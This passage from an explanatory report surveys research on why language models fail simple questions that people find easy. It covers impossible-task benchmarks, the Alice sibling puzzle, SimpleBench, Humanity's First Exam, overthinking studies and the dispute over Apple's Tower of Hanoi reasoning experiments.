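| GLM-5.1 | 27.1% | 28.6% | 44.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 23.8% | 59.7% | 16.1% |

GLM-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1 avoided the trap about equally often, but GLM-5.1 went ahead without objecting only half as often as DeepSeek-R1. A user who reads GLM-5.1's whole response is therefore more likely to learn that the plan is impossible. Similarly, in the car wash test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 noted that one might need to drive the car into the car wash but still chose walking.

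These percentages do not describe ordinary use, because Wu and colleagues chose items that made a model fail. A strong reasoning model attempted each draft. If it failed and the wording was natural enough, the draft qualified for the benchmark. If it answered a naturally worded draft correctly, another model rewrote the draft to hide the obstacle better. The researchers kept up to five versions of each scenario, so the 1,145 items may come from as few as 229 scenarios. Wu and colleagues say the benchmark is meant to expose weaknesses, not to estimate how often they occur in everyday use.

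People did not answer the questions either. The obstacles are obvious when stated briefly, but some people would probably also miss them in a request full of quantities and schedules. The models did worse on items with more numbers, although the extra numbers don't change the obstacle, such as the fact that a slotted spoon can't hold water.

To test for knowledge, Wu and colleagues went back to the cases in which four of the models had mentioned the obstacle but gone ahead with the task anyway. They asked again in three ways: with a mild hint to consider feasibility, with the obstacle stated explicitly, and as a plain factual question without the original task. With the second and third versions, all four models answered correctly in more than 90% of these cases. GLM-5.1 and Kimi-K2 also passed 90% with only the mild hint.

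Wu and colleagues conclude that models have the relevant common sense and that the framing of the task suppresses it. Their experiment supports this only for the cases it covered, in which the model had already mentioned the obstacle, already showing that it knew about it. For Claude Opus 4.6, one of the four models, these cases made up 13.2% of all items. On another 41.1%, the model went ahead without objecting, and the experiment does not show whether it lacked the knowledge in those cases.

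A second experiment is more informative because it used the whole benchmark. The researchers tried adding three different general instructions to the prompts of two models, and all three raised the avoidance rate substantially. The most effective was to check first whether the task was physically feasible. An instruction like this contains no facts about spoons or banknotes, so the models must often have had the knowledge they needed. It might also make a model object needlessly to sensible requests, but this benchmark cannot be used to test for that because all its requests are impossible.

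### Alice's brother and her sisters

The questions so far differ in many ways, so it is hard to tell why a model fails on one and succeeds on another. The Alice in Wonderland problem allows a cleaner comparison. Alice has N brothers and M sisters. How many sisters does Alice's brother have?

Suppose Alice has three brothers and six sisters. Each of her brothers has seven sisters, the same six plus Alice. In general, if Alice has M sisters, each brother has M + 1, and the number of brothers doesn't matter. The tempting mistake is to forget Alice and answer M.

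With four brothers and two sisters, the answer is three, and the problem is no harder for a person than before. A model that reliably worked out M + 1 would be equally accurate on both versions. *Detecting Generalization Deficits in Large Language and Reasoning Models* (Nezhurina et al., 2026) found that the accuracy of most leading models varied widely between versions of the problem with the same structure and difficulty. Many models almost never solved the problem, despite high scores on standard benchmarks. Reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 and o1-mini were clearly more accurate than ordinary ones, but their accuracy still varied widely.

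Using control problems of similar form, Nezhurina et al. showed that the models had not merely misread a number or a word. They also found that ordinary models confidently defended wrong answers with plausible-sounding explanations.

These fluctuations are a bigger problem for predicting errors than a low score. All versions are equally hard for people, so human difficulty cannot explain why a model solves one and fails another. A person who has explained that Alice counts as a sister will also get the next version right, whatever the numbers. A model's correct answer to one version was much weaker evidence that it would solve the next. However, the reasoning models named in the study date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones do considerably better on simple questions in general.

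### How the latest models do

Models' scores have risen on SimpleBench, a set of trick questions and everyday situations. The benchmark has 213 multiple-choice questions with six options each, and a model's score is its average accuracy over five runs, according to *SimpleBench*, a page by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. An early leaderboard in SimpleBench's *Where Everyday Human Reasoning Still Surpasses Frontier Models* lists GPT-4o at 17.8%, barely above the 16.7% expected from guessing, and o1-preview at 41.7%. In November 2025, Gemini 3 Pro led with 76.4%.

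The human baseline on SimpleBench is 83.7%, and the best models are now roughly level with it. Tabbit's *SimpleBench* (2026), a record kept by a browser company, lists Claude Fable 5.1 at 86.6% and GPT-6 Astra at 83.6% on 8 September 2026, but these figures are second-hand and Tabbit marks them as unverified. The comparison is also rough because the baseline comes from nine participants who answered 25 questions each, which leaves an uncertainty of about five points either way, even ignoring differences between the participants. These nine people got about one in six of the supposedly simple questions wrong.

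Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) took more care to establish that their questions are easy. Their Google benchmark, *Humanity's First Exam*, came out in November 2026 and has 544 prompts, 58% of them with images. One asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The researchers wrote the questions themselves, drawing on model failures that had gone viral on social media, and kept only those that reviewers considered simple and that would seem absurd for a model to get wrong.

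Kelly and colleagues then gave each of 315 candidate questions to four people, who worked without a calculator or other tools. One answer in five was wrong, and the reviewer who checked the answers attributed nearly all of these errors to the people rather than the questions. Many people can therefore get a question wrong even if it looked simple to whoever chose it. The researchers kept only questions that at least three of the four people had solved, and 136 remained after further checks. People answered these correctly 90.8% of the time and typically needed about a minute. The car wash question, which 71.5% of people answered correctly, would have passed the three-out-of-four rule about two times in three.

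Each of the 136 questions has three variants that change details such as the names or the layout. The strictest score counts a question and its variants as solved only if a model answers all four prompts correctly four times in a row, which takes 16 correct answers. A model that got a random 1% of answers wrong would fail about 15% of these groups.

| Model | Single answers correct | All 16 answers correct |
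|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 83.6% | 41.6% |

The first column is the better guide for someone who asks a question once, and the second for someone who builds a service that must get such questions right every time. Both columns probably show worse results than everyday use would, because the researchers selected prompts that had each made at least one of several earlier models fail. Most of the 18 models in the final test came out after the questions were complete, so the researchers could not have chosen questions because those models failed them.

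The Alice problem's pattern recurs here. When one of the 12 best models failed in a group of four prompts, it usually failed on only one and solved the other three every time. In one spatial reasoning group, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same variant, which accounted for 78 of the group's 89 wrong answers. Human participants saw only the original questions, so some variants may be harder for people too. But the researchers had checked the spatial reasoning group by hand and found its logic consistent.

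The models did no better on the questions that people found easiest. On average, the 18 models got 89% right on the original questions that all four people had solved, and 93% on those that three had solved. This small difference may be due to chance, because four people are a coarse measure of difficulty. If 90% of people can solve a question, there is still about a one-in-three chance that at least one of four will miss it. Still, there is no sign that the models stop making errors once questions are easy enough for people. At least one model failed at least once on 60 of the 86 questions that all four people had solved.

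The kind of error has changed since the car wash test. A language model that classified the failures attributed 73% of wrong answers to misperceiving an image, such as miscounting objects or misjudging a direction. It attributed only 8% to accepting a false premise or answering a familiar version of the question instead of the one in the prompt. Extra reasoning helped much more with text than with images. When Kelly and colleagues raised Gemini 4 Carbon's effort from low to high, its strict score rose from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and symbolic tasks but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on vision. A user who sees the model solve a text puzzle may therefore expect too much of it on a question with a photograph.

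### Easy questions compared with research physics

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra et al., 2026) tested GPT-6 Astra on 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics. The model got 49 right, at an average cost of under $3 each. A typical problem would take a world expert up to about a day. The researchers first marked several correct answers wrong because the human solutions contained errors.

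GPT-6 Astra got 3.2% of single answers wrong on Humanity's First Exam and 2% wrong on the physics calculations. People need about a minute for a typical exam question, while a typical physics calculation takes them several hours and requires special training. If the model's errors tracked human difficulty across different kinds of task, its error rate should have been far higher on the physics calculations.

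The comparison shows that success on expert problems does not guarantee success on simple ones, especially those with images. It does not show that GPT-6 Astra is worse at easy questions than at research physics. One failure in 50 is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 11%. The easy questions also came from a search for things that models get wrong, and the model would presumably fail much less often on a random sample of one-minute questions.

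The two kinds of error also differ in how easily a user can catch them. Checking a research calculation may take an expert most of a day, while recounting the mugs in a picture takes seconds. But the user has to think to recount them, and the answer may give little reason to. When models failed on prompts in Humanity's First Exam, about 40% of their answers were off by one or had a single wrong element.

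## Overthinking on easy problems

Researchers use "overthinking" to mean either that reasoning models waste tokens on easy items by continuing after they have found the answer, or that the additional reasoning makes them wrong. *Thinking Past the Answer* (Caldarella, Talon and colleagues, 2026) calls wasted reasoning "verbose" overthinking, and calls overthinking "harmful" when a model reaches a correct answer and then ends with an incorrect one. Only harmful overthinking changes which items a model gets wrong. If it occurred mainly on easy items, extended reasoning would weaken difficulty concordance.

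### Thirteen solutions to 2 + 3

The best-known early study is *Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?* by Chen, Xu and colleagues, which first circulated in December 2024. It examined two reasoning models, QwQ-32B-Preview and DeepSeek-R1. The researchers defined a "solution" as any part of a response that explicitly contains an answer, and used another language model to split each response into solutions.

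QwQ correctly added 2 and 3 within 39 tokens, but its full response ran to 901 tokens and contained 13 solutions. It counted objects, checked the result by subtraction, converted the numbers to binary and Roman numerals, and considered modular arithmetic. On average, reasoning models used 1,953% more tokens on this question than ordinary models to reach the same answer.

QwQ and DeepSeek-R1 both produced more solutions for easier problems in MATH-500, a set of 500 high-school competition problems graded from level 1 to level 5. QwQ averaged 3.7 solutions on levels 1 and 2 and 3.0 on levels 4 and 5, while DeepSeek-R1 averaged 4.6 and 3.9. The differences between test sets were smaller and less consistent. QwQ averaged 3.5 solutions on the elementary-school problems in ASDiv, 3.1 on the harder GSM8K and 3.2 on MATH-500, the hardest of the three.

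Total length still increased with difficulty, from 742 tokens on ASDiv to 2,408 on MATH-500 for QwQ, but the models repeated themselves more often on easy problems because each solution was short. Their training may have encouraged this repetition. For example, the reward for DeepSeek-R1-Zero included no penalty for redundant checks.

In more than 92% of responses that contained a correct answer, the first solution was already correct. The later solutions added little, but they did not noticeably reduce accuracy. QwQ and DeepSeek-R1 solved about 97% of ASDiv problems, slightly more than the two ordinary models in the comparison. Chen and colleagues trained QwQ toward responses that stop after confirming the answer once. This roughly halved the number of tokens it used on ASDiv, while accuracy went from 96.9% to 96.8%. If the redundant solutions had been causing many errors, removing them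 should have raised accuracy.

### Switching too early on hard problems

Several of the same researchers found a different pattern on hard problems, which they call underthinking (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *Thoughts Are All Over the Place*). A model underthinks when it abandons a promising approach before working it out. The researchers divided traces into "thoughts" wherever the model changed its approach, often with a word such as "alternatively". In one example, QwQ went through 25 thoughts. The first could have led to the answer, but the model left it after 411 tokens, wrote about 7,270 more and finally guessed.

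The number of thoughts increased with problem difficulty. On the 2024 AIME, wrong responses contained 225% more tokens and 418% more switches between thoughts than correct ones. This helps explain why a long trace can be a warning sign, but it does not by itself show that switching causes errors, since a hard problem can lead to both.

Wang and colleagues report that more than 70% of wrong responses contained at least one correct thought, but some of those thoughts were probably misjudged. Two language models, which had been given the correct answer, judged whether each thought could lead to it. In a test of this method, they accepted about 18% of incorrect thoughts. If such mistakes are independent, a response with six thoughts, all incorrect, has a 70% chance of appearing to contain a correct one. Stronger evidence comes from an experiment that made QwQ less likely to produce words that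 signal a switch to a new thought. QwQ's accuracy improved on the difficult test sets, so at least some of the switching had been harmful.

### Simple questions with and without thinking

A more direct way to test for harm on easy items is to switch a model's thinking on and off. Aggarwal, Kim and colleagues (2025) did this in *OptimalThinkingBench* as part of a comparison of 33 models. Their benchmark has a set of hard reasoning problems and an easy set, which contains 1,327 general questions and 133 MATH problems from levels 1 and 2. One of the general questions is how long a one-metre steel rod is in centimetres.

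Llama 4 Maverick, a non-reasoning language model, wrote the general questions and their answers. It then answered each question eight times, and the researchers kept the question only if all eight answers matched its original answer. The filter did not involve people, so "easy" here means only that a language model answered consistently without extended reasoning.

Aggarwal and colleagues measured waste by giving a correct answer full credit if the model used no thinking tokens, half credit if it used 500, and no credit if it used 1,000 or more. Qwen3-8B scored 95.8 without thinking and 16.3 with it. But calculations from their reported accuracies show that Qwen3-8B and the other models in the table were more accurate with thinking.

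| Model | Wrong without thinking | Wrong with thinking | Average thinking tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.6% | 0.7% | 706 |
| Qwen3-235B | 3.1% | 1.7% | 1,632 |
| Qwen3-8B | 4.1% | 1.9% | 1,588 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 11.0% | 6.2% | 1,519 |

The researchers conclude that models often think for hundreds of tokens on the simplest questions without improving. The gains are small in percentage points because the models had little room to improve. But thinking removed between 44% and 73% of the errors in these four models, which is considerable for a user who does not check easy answers.

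Thinking did make some answers worse. The researchers generated 128 responses per model to find questions on which the difference was reliable. In some cases, a model found the right answer, then introduced conflicting information and changed its answer. These cases were too rare to outweigh the errors that thinking prevented.

In *Do LLMs Really Need 10+ Thoughts*, Zhang, Mohananey and colleagues (2025) measured difficulty by school grade, which is closer to people's experience. They tested Qwen3-235B on ASDiv problems from grades 1 to 5 and on GSM8K, whose problems they consider solvable by a bright middle-school student.

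| Problems | Wrong without thinking | Wrong with thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Grade 1 | 2.6% | 0.0% |
| Grade 2 | 7.1% | 4.1% |
| Grade 3 | 11.0% | 3.3% |
| Grade 4 | 16.6% | 6.6% |
| Grade 5 | 24.0% | 9.6% |
| GSM8K | 25.3% | 8.5% |

Thinking reduced errors at every level, but it did not reverse the order of difficulty, since errors still generally increased with school grade. It also made responses five to nine times as long. The size of the benefit is doubtful because the results without thinking look unusually poor. In the study by Chen and colleagues, the older and smaller Llama 3.3 got only 7.4% of GSM8K problems wrong without extended reasoning.

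Apple's 2025 puzzle experiments are an exception, since ordinary models did as well as reasoning models or better on the smallest puzzles.

How much a model reasons also depends on superficial features of the question. Aggarwal and colleagues added irrelevant options to multiple-choice questions, and each one lengthened the trace by about 42 tokens. Traces were also longer for questions with numerical answers, even when the answer was a simple fact. A long trace on an easy question may therefore reflect the question's format.

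### Probing the answer along a trace

Comparing a model with and without thinking shows the overall effect of a trace, but not whether the trace helps at first and does harm later. Researchers can test for this by stopping the trace at intervals and asking for an answer each time. The largest study of this kind, *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (Guan, Li and colleagues, October 2026), covers six open models and 963 questions, with 16 traces for each model on each question.

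The researchers cut each trace into steps of roughly 256 tokens. After each step, they had the model answer 16 times from the trace so far, and recorded the share of correct answers. They also did this before the first step and at the end of the trace. The peak is the earliest point at which this share reaches its highest value. From it they calculated two measures:

- The Overthinking Ratio is the share of the trace's thinking tokens that come after the peak.
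- Accuracy Degradation is the share of correct answers at the peak minus the share at the end of the trace.

Suppose a trace has 4,000 tokens. Accuracy peaks after 1,000 tokens, when 15 of 16 answers are correct, and falls to 14 of 16 by the end. The Overthinking Ratio is then 75%, and Accuracy Degradation is 6.25 percentage points. The table gives the averages across the six models.

| Benchmark | Accuracy without thinking | Accuracy with full thinking | Overthinking Ratio | Accuracy Degradation |
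|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 69.1% | 94.6% | 78.8% | 1.83 points |
| AIME | 13.1% | 67.2% | 57.2% | 4.88 points |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 25.8% | 62.1% | 59.9% | 12.42 points |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | 37.0% | 63.2% | 61.4% | 16.98 points |

The 78.8% for MATH-500 is a share of tokens, not of problems. On average, almost four-fifths of a trace came after the peak, but accuracy then fell by only 1.83 points. The models usually found the right answer early and kept it. On GPQA, a smaller share of the trace came after the peak, yet accuracy fell by 16.98 points. The amount of surplus reasoning is thus a poor guide to the harm it does. (MATH-500 is easy only by comparison, since most people would struggle with competition mathematics.)

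Full thinking raised accuracy on GPQA from 37.0% to 63.2%, so the 16.98-point loss does not mean that thinking was harmful overall. The loss is measured against the best point in each trace, which nobody can identify without knowing the correct answer.

Choosing the best point in hindsight also exaggerates the loss. Suppose a model chooses evenly between two options throughout a trace, so each answer has a 50% chance of being correct. With 16 answers at each of 22 points, the highest share of correct answers at any point will be about 73% by luck alone. The study would record a loss of about 23 percentage points, even though the reasoning changed nothing. This matters less on MATH-500, where the models usually answer consistently and correctly.

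A robustness check by Guan and colleagues suggests that luck does contribute to Accuracy Degradation. The average across all benchmarks was 11.07 points with 4 answers per point and 9.03 with 16. The published values for 4, 8, 12 and 16 answers closely fit a curve that would level off at about 7 points with unlimited answers. Some of the remaining degradation could still come from traces that switch between options and happen to reach the correct one along the way.

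Caldarella and colleagues also stopped traces at the first correct answer, mostly in models that reason about images. They too found the largest losses on the harder benchmarks. They argue that lucky guessing is not the main explanation, because harmful overthinking was about twice as common when the model had to write its own answer as when it chose from a list, where guessing is easier.

### How often a correct answer is lost

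A fairer test starts from a correct answer and measures how often further reasoning loses it. Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026), in *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, did this with a DeepSeek model of 1.5 billion parameters. They selected 379 traces that had a correct answer at an early checkpoint, regardless of how the traces ended. They then had the model continue four times from each checkpoint.

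Continuing lowered the model's accuracy by an average of 3.6 points. In 348 of the 379 cases, all four continuations kept the correct answer, and a few problems accounted for most of the losses. The average loss on levels 3 to 5 of MATH-500 was 4.2 points, which implies that continuing did less harm to this model's accuracy on the easier problems in levels 1 and 2.

Zhou, Rong and Lin also explain why accuracy can appear to fall as reasoning gets longer. Researchers often calculate accuracy at each length using only the traces still running. Traces on easier problems tend to finish early with correct answers, so the remaining traces are increasingly on hard problems, and their accuracy can fall even if no answer gets worse. In a DeepSeek model with 7 billion parameters, accuracy among unfinished traces fell by 4.4 points between 2,048 and 4,096 tokens. The traces that continued had become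 20.0 points more accurate, but removing the finished ones lowered the average by 24.4 points.

The researchers calculated that a perfect stopping rule, one that knew the correct answers and ended each trace at its best checkpoint, would raise accuracy by 1.8 points in the smaller model and 2.5 in the larger one. It would also cut the smaller model's token use by 39%, so most of the benefit would come from using fewer tokens.

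Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *When More Thinking Hurts*, report contrary evidence that longer reasoning becomes harmful much sooner on easy problems. They controlled the length of reasoning traces in two 32-billion-parameter models, adding the word "Wait" whenever a model tried to finish too early. Changes from right to wrong answers began to outnumber changes from wrong to right at about 2,000 tokens on level 1 and 2 problems, compared with about 8,000 on level 5 problems.

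But a model that would have stopped by itself is not normally prompted again and again to reconsider. The result applies to models that are forced to continue, which matters for developers who set a minimum amount of reasoning. To check whether the harm also occurs naturally, the researchers examined 312 traces that had exceeded 8,000 tokens without intervention, and found lower accuracy in the longer ones. This comparison has the flaw that Zhou, Rong and Lin describe, because the longer traces probably come from harder problems.

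### When irrelevant details mislead a model

Longer reasoning can cause errors on very easy questions that contain distracting information. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) looked for tasks on which accuracy falls as reasoning gets longer. In one task, each prompt starts with the statement that someone has an apple and an orange and ends with the question of how many fruits they have, to which the answer is always two. The prompt also includes one to five irrelevant statements between the opening statement and the question, for example about probabilities.

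With little or no reasoning, the models were almost always right. When the researchers sorted five responses to each question by length, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from nearly 100% for the shortest to between 85% and 90% for the longest. With five distractors, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell from 70% to 30%. OpenAI's o3 was more stable.

The traces suggest that this happened because the models tried to use all the information in the prompt, so they began calculating with the irrelevant numbers. Some considered the simple answer but returned to the distractors, and a longer trace gave them more opportunities to do so. The models failed similarly on SaliTrap requests full of quantities, where they started calculating although the plan was impossible.

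Sorting responses to the same question by length avoids comparing easy problems with hard ones, but it does not prove that length causes the errors, because a confused model may write more. The researchers also asked the models for different amounts of reasoning. Claude Opus 4 again became less accurate when it reasoned more, which is good evidence of a causal effect. DeepSeek-R1's sharp decline did not appear in this test, so its longest responses may have been a symptom of confusion.

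Familiar wording can have a similar effect. In another version, the prompt mentions a room of people and the chance that two of them share a birthday, but the question is how many rooms there are, and the answer is one. Models matched the prompt to the birthday paradox, a well-known probability problem, and applied its complicated solution. Adding distractors tended to improve accuracy, especially for o3, apparently because they made the paradox harder to recognise.

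Gema and colleagues infer that models and people perceive difficulty differently, since the distractors do not change the question. But they did not test people on the task, and some people would probably also try to use the numbers. The effect also did not extend to easy arithmetic in general. On GSM8K and three other standard arithmetic sets, accuracy remained high as reasoning got longer.

*Lost in the Noise* (2026), a later study, supports the role of distractors. It compared shorter and longer responses on four benchmarks. Without distractors, longer responses were less accurate on two and more accurate on the other two. With misleading material in the prompt, they were less accurate on all four, in every model tested. A user who asks a simple question about a long pasted document may therefore be more likely to get a wrong answer than they would expect for such an easy question.

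### Mainly a cost, and less wasteful in some newer models

On plainly worded easy questions, overthinking mainly wastes tokens and time. The extra reasoning occasionally replaces a correct answer with a wrong one, but it prevents more errors than it causes. The main exceptions are easy questions with irrelevant details or misleadingly familiar wording, which may seem no harder to a person. Otherwise, harmful overthinking is more common on harder questions.

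Most of the studies used older or smaller models, which makes it harder to tell whether models from 2026 overthink less. Even the October 2026 probing study tested models from 2025. Zhou, Rong and Lin included one model from 2026, Qwen3.5-2B, and found that 1.9% of its traces reached a correct answer early and ended with a wrong one. The rate for the older DeepSeek models was a little over 3%, but the uncertainty ranges overlap.

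The best recent evidence on how models distribute their effort is *TuringSpace* (Ding, Zhai and colleagues, November 2026). It tested current models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, on 125 interactive visual puzzles. Stronger models did not think more than weaker ones overall, but they spent a larger share of their thinking on hard tasks. This suggests that the best models waste less thinking on easy tasks, at least on this kind of puzzle. It is also consistent with OpenAI's and Anthropic's statements that their models reason less on simple tasks.

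Using less reasoning on easy questions can make a model less reliable. Gemini 4 Carbon needed high effort to consistently answer the mathematical and symbolic questions in Humanity's First Exam that people find simple.

More reasoning is less useful when a model has misread a picture. People solved 94.1% of the TuringSpace puzzles, typically in about half a minute, while GPT-6 Astra solved 74.1%. The strongest models failed mostly because they misread the screen. Ding and colleagues also found that open-weight models rarely corrected an early mistaken belief in their reasoning and instead invented evidence to support it.

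## The Tower of Hanoi experiments and the dispute over accuracy collapse

Benchmark problems differ in many ways at once, which makes it hard to see how a model's errors change as one kind of problem gets harder. In *The Illusion of Thinking* (June 2025), Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple tested reasoning models on puzzles that they could enlarge one piece at a time. The models solved the small puzzles, did worse on larger ones and failed almost every time beyond a certain size. Critics objected that the experiments measured something other than reasoning, and several groups have since run their own versions.

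### Four puzzles of adjustable size

The researchers had noticed that people scored higher on the 2025 AIME mathematics exam than on the 2024 one, while models scored lower. The human scores suggest that the 2025 exam was easier, so the models may have seen the 2024 problems in their training data. Puzzles reduce this risk because the prompt contains all the rules and the researchers can generate versions of new sizes.

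In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from the first of three pegs to the third, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. To move eight disks, the player moves the top seven to the spare peg, moves the largest to the third peg, and moves the seven on top of it. Each extra disk therefore roughly doubles the minimum number of moves, which is 127 for seven disks, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten.

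| Puzzle | Task | Fewest moves | Where accuracy collapsed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move n disks to another peg | 2ⁿ − 1 | About 8 disks (255 moves) |
| Checker Jumping | Swap n red and n blue checkers by sliding and jumping forward | (n + 1)² − 1 | About 4 of each colour (24 moves) |
| River Crossing | Ferry n actors and their n agents across a river | 11 for three pairs | About 3 pairs (11 moves) |
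| Blocks World | Rearrange n blocks into a given stack | Roughly proportional to n | By 30 blocks |

In River Crossing, no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too. The boat holds two people in puzzles with up to three pairs and three people in larger ones.

Shojaee and colleagues compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without thinking, and DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, which is not a reasoning model. They also tested o3-mini and a smaller DeepSeek reasoning model. Each model made 25 attempts at each puzzle size, and Claude and the DeepSeek models could use up to 64,000 tokens. A program checked every move. Solutions could be longer than necessary, but a single illegal move made the answer wrong.

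### Three regimes and falling effort

On the smallest puzzles, the ordinary models matched or outperformed the reasoning models and used fewer tokens. The reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles, but both kinds failed completely on the largest, so extended reasoning delayed the collapse without preventing it. The paper's three regimes also appeared when the researchers gave both models in a pair the same total number of tokens, so that the ordinary model could make more attempts.

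Claude with thinking was almost perfect on five disks. According to *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, an article by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus in Communications of the ACM, the model solved fewer than 80% of the seven-disk puzzles and almost none with eight. DeepSeek-R1 still solved 18.2% with eight disks, but its accuracy collapsed at nine.

The models' traces grew longer with puzzle size at first but became shorter near the collapse, even though most were well below the token limit. The drop was larger in o3-mini than in Claude. Shojaee and colleagues see this as a limit on how far current models can increase their reasoning as problems get harder. The pattern could mislead users, because a short trace would normally suggest that the model found the problem easy.

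The mistakes also came early. With ten disks, the first wrong move was typically around move 100 of 1,023, and with eight disks it was around move 40 or 50 of 255. Claude sometimes made more than 100 correct moves with ten disks but fewer than 50 with twelve. This is odd because the shortest twelve-disk solution begins with the entire ten-disk solution, so a person who had learned to solve ten disks would already know the first quarter of the moves for twelve.

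### Supplying the algorithm

In a further test, the researchers put a solution procedure in the prompt for the Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping. Accuracy did not improve, and it still collapsed at about the same puzzle size. They concluded that the models had trouble carrying out steps as well as finding them.

Critics suggested that the models already knew the Hanoi procedure, which is in many programming textbooks, so giving it to them again added nothing. Shojaee and colleagues replied that the result was the same for the less familiar Checker Jumping. But the Hanoi procedure determines every move, while the Checker Jumping procedure is a search that tries each possible move and backs out of dead ends, so a model following it still has to find the solution. The Checker Jumping result is therefore weak evidence about whether models can carry out known steps.

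The Tower of Hanoi result is harder to dismiss because the models could not reliably apply the procedure to eight disks, even if they knew it all along.

### A comment paper intended as satire

The best-known reply was *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a short comment paper from the same month. Alex Lawsen worked on AI governance at Open Philanthropy, a funding organisation. The paper's first version listed the model Claude Opus as lead author, under the name "C. Opus, Anthropic". Some readers thought the company Anthropic had written the reply, and RCR Wireless had to correct its article *Anthropic fires back*, which said so.

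In the revised version, Lawsen says that he contributed the main idea, ran the experiments and noticed the key mistake in River Crossing, while Claude did most of the writing. He removed Claude's name because the preprint server does not allow AI authors.

Lawsen later said that the paper was a joke, and The Decoder reported that he had never meant it as a genuine rebuttal. In Lawsen's account, quoted by Kellogg (2025) in *Bluesky Thread*, a researcher told him that real conference submissions were often about as good as his paper. He realised that his satire was "indistinguishable from what many people are aiming to pass off as legit" and that he had "messed up". Marcus, in *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*, dismissed the paper as an error-ridden joke.

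The paper did contain errors, but its origin is not evidence of whether its objections are right. One objection led Apple's researchers to change their experiment, while another largely failed.

### Output limits and chance errors

Lawsen argued that the models failed on large Hanoi puzzles because the answers were too long to write out. His original calculation assumed that a model would restate the full list of moves after every step, which would reach the 64,000-token limit at about seven disks. Commenters pointed out that the models wrote the list only once. At Lawsen's revised estimate of ten tokens per move, eight disks take about 2,550 tokens, and even the 4,095 moves for twelve disks fit within the limit.

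The revised comment accepts that the collapse came well before the limit, but argues that models cut long answers short. It cites an output in which a model stopped "to avoid making this too long". Shojaee and colleagues replied that the first errors came early in the solution. They also removed puzzles with more than twelve disks from the paper. The moves in a shortened answer should still be correct, so shortening does not explain a wrong move at step 40. It may still explain some of the failures, and perhaps some of the fall in reasoning effort.

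Another objection was that random token selection could explain the collapse, since even a tiny error rate adds up over thousands of tokens. To test this, the researchers ran DeepSeek-R1 at temperature zero, where it always picks the most likely token. The collapse remained, and in two puzzles it came earlier. R1's accuracy on the eight-disk Tower of Hanoi fell from 18.2% at the normal setting to zero, and its accuracy on Blocks World with four blocks fell from 44.1% to nearly zero.

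Random token choice was therefore not the main cause, at least in this model. But the test does not rule out accumulated errors, because the most likely token can also be wrong, and a longer solution has more places where this can happen.

Shojaee and colleagues also pointed to River Crossing and Checker Jumping, where models failed on puzzles that take only 11 and 24 moves to solve. Output length cannot explain failures on solutions this short. In one River Crossing trace with only two pairs, Claude wrote that "the constraint is not clear to me".

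### Impossible crossings and counting moves

Lawsen was right that some of the River Crossing puzzles had no solution. A boat that holds three people can get at most five pairs across. The original experiments included puzzles with more pairs and counted every answer to them as a failure, so a model that correctly recognised one as impossible would have scored zero.

The revised paper keeps only puzzles with fewer than six pairs and says only that the puzzle's dynamics change at larger sizes. The researchers maintain that their conclusion stands because accuracy had mostly collapsed by three pairs, a size that is solvable. This is a fair reply for the models they tested.

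Lawsen also objected to using the number of moves to measure difficulty. Blocks World takes far fewer moves than the Tower of Hanoi but gives the player more options at each step, whereas each of the many moves in the Tower of Hanoi follows from a simple rule. According to Lawsen, the prompt also asked for the shortest solution, which is much harder to find than any working solution, even though the checking program accepted any that worked. The prompt in the revised paper no longer asks for the shortest solution.

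The Apple results support Lawsen on this point. Models solved more than half of the Hanoi puzzles that needed about 100 moves but consistently failed on River Crossing puzzles that needed about ten. River Crossing also has fewer possible positions. Three pairs of people and the boat can be split between the two banks in only 128 ways, even counting forbidden ones, while eight Hanoi disks can be arranged in 6,561 ways.

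Shojaee and colleagues agree that puzzles cannot be compared by move count, and say they used size mainly to follow a model's behaviour within each puzzle. They suspect, but did not test, that the models had seen few larger River Crossing puzzles in training because these are rare on the web.

### A program for 15 disks

Lawsen's remaining objection was that models could solve much larger Hanoi puzzles in another format. He asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 for a program that prints the solution for 15 disks. Writing out the 32,767 moves would take about 330,000 tokens, but the models needed fewer than 5,000 for the program. Lawsen reports "very high accuracy", though he gives no figures and says he could not afford enough trials for reliable statistics.

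A program that solves the Tower of Hanoi for 15 disks is no harder to write than one for three, because the same few lines of code work for any number of disks. The result therefore shows that the models could reproduce the general procedure, but not that they could follow it for hundreds of moves.

Shojaee and colleagues replied that the training data probably contains such programs, and that their aim was to study reasoning rather than obtain correct answers. They compared this to an exam in which students must work out integrals by hand even though software could do it. The AI researcher Lawrence Chan, quoted in The Decoder, asked why anyone should judge a language model without its tools when even ordinary chatbots can run code.

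Whether a test should allow code depends on its purpose. Researchers studying what a model can do in its reasoning trace have good reason to forbid code, but a test of whether a chatbot will give users correct answers should include the tools the chatbot normally has.

### Re-tests with shorter answers and a visible board

*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, July 2025) tested whether shorter answers would prevent the collapse. The researchers asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few Hanoi moves at a time and started each new request from the position the model had reached. They ran ten trials for each puzzle size from three to ten disks.

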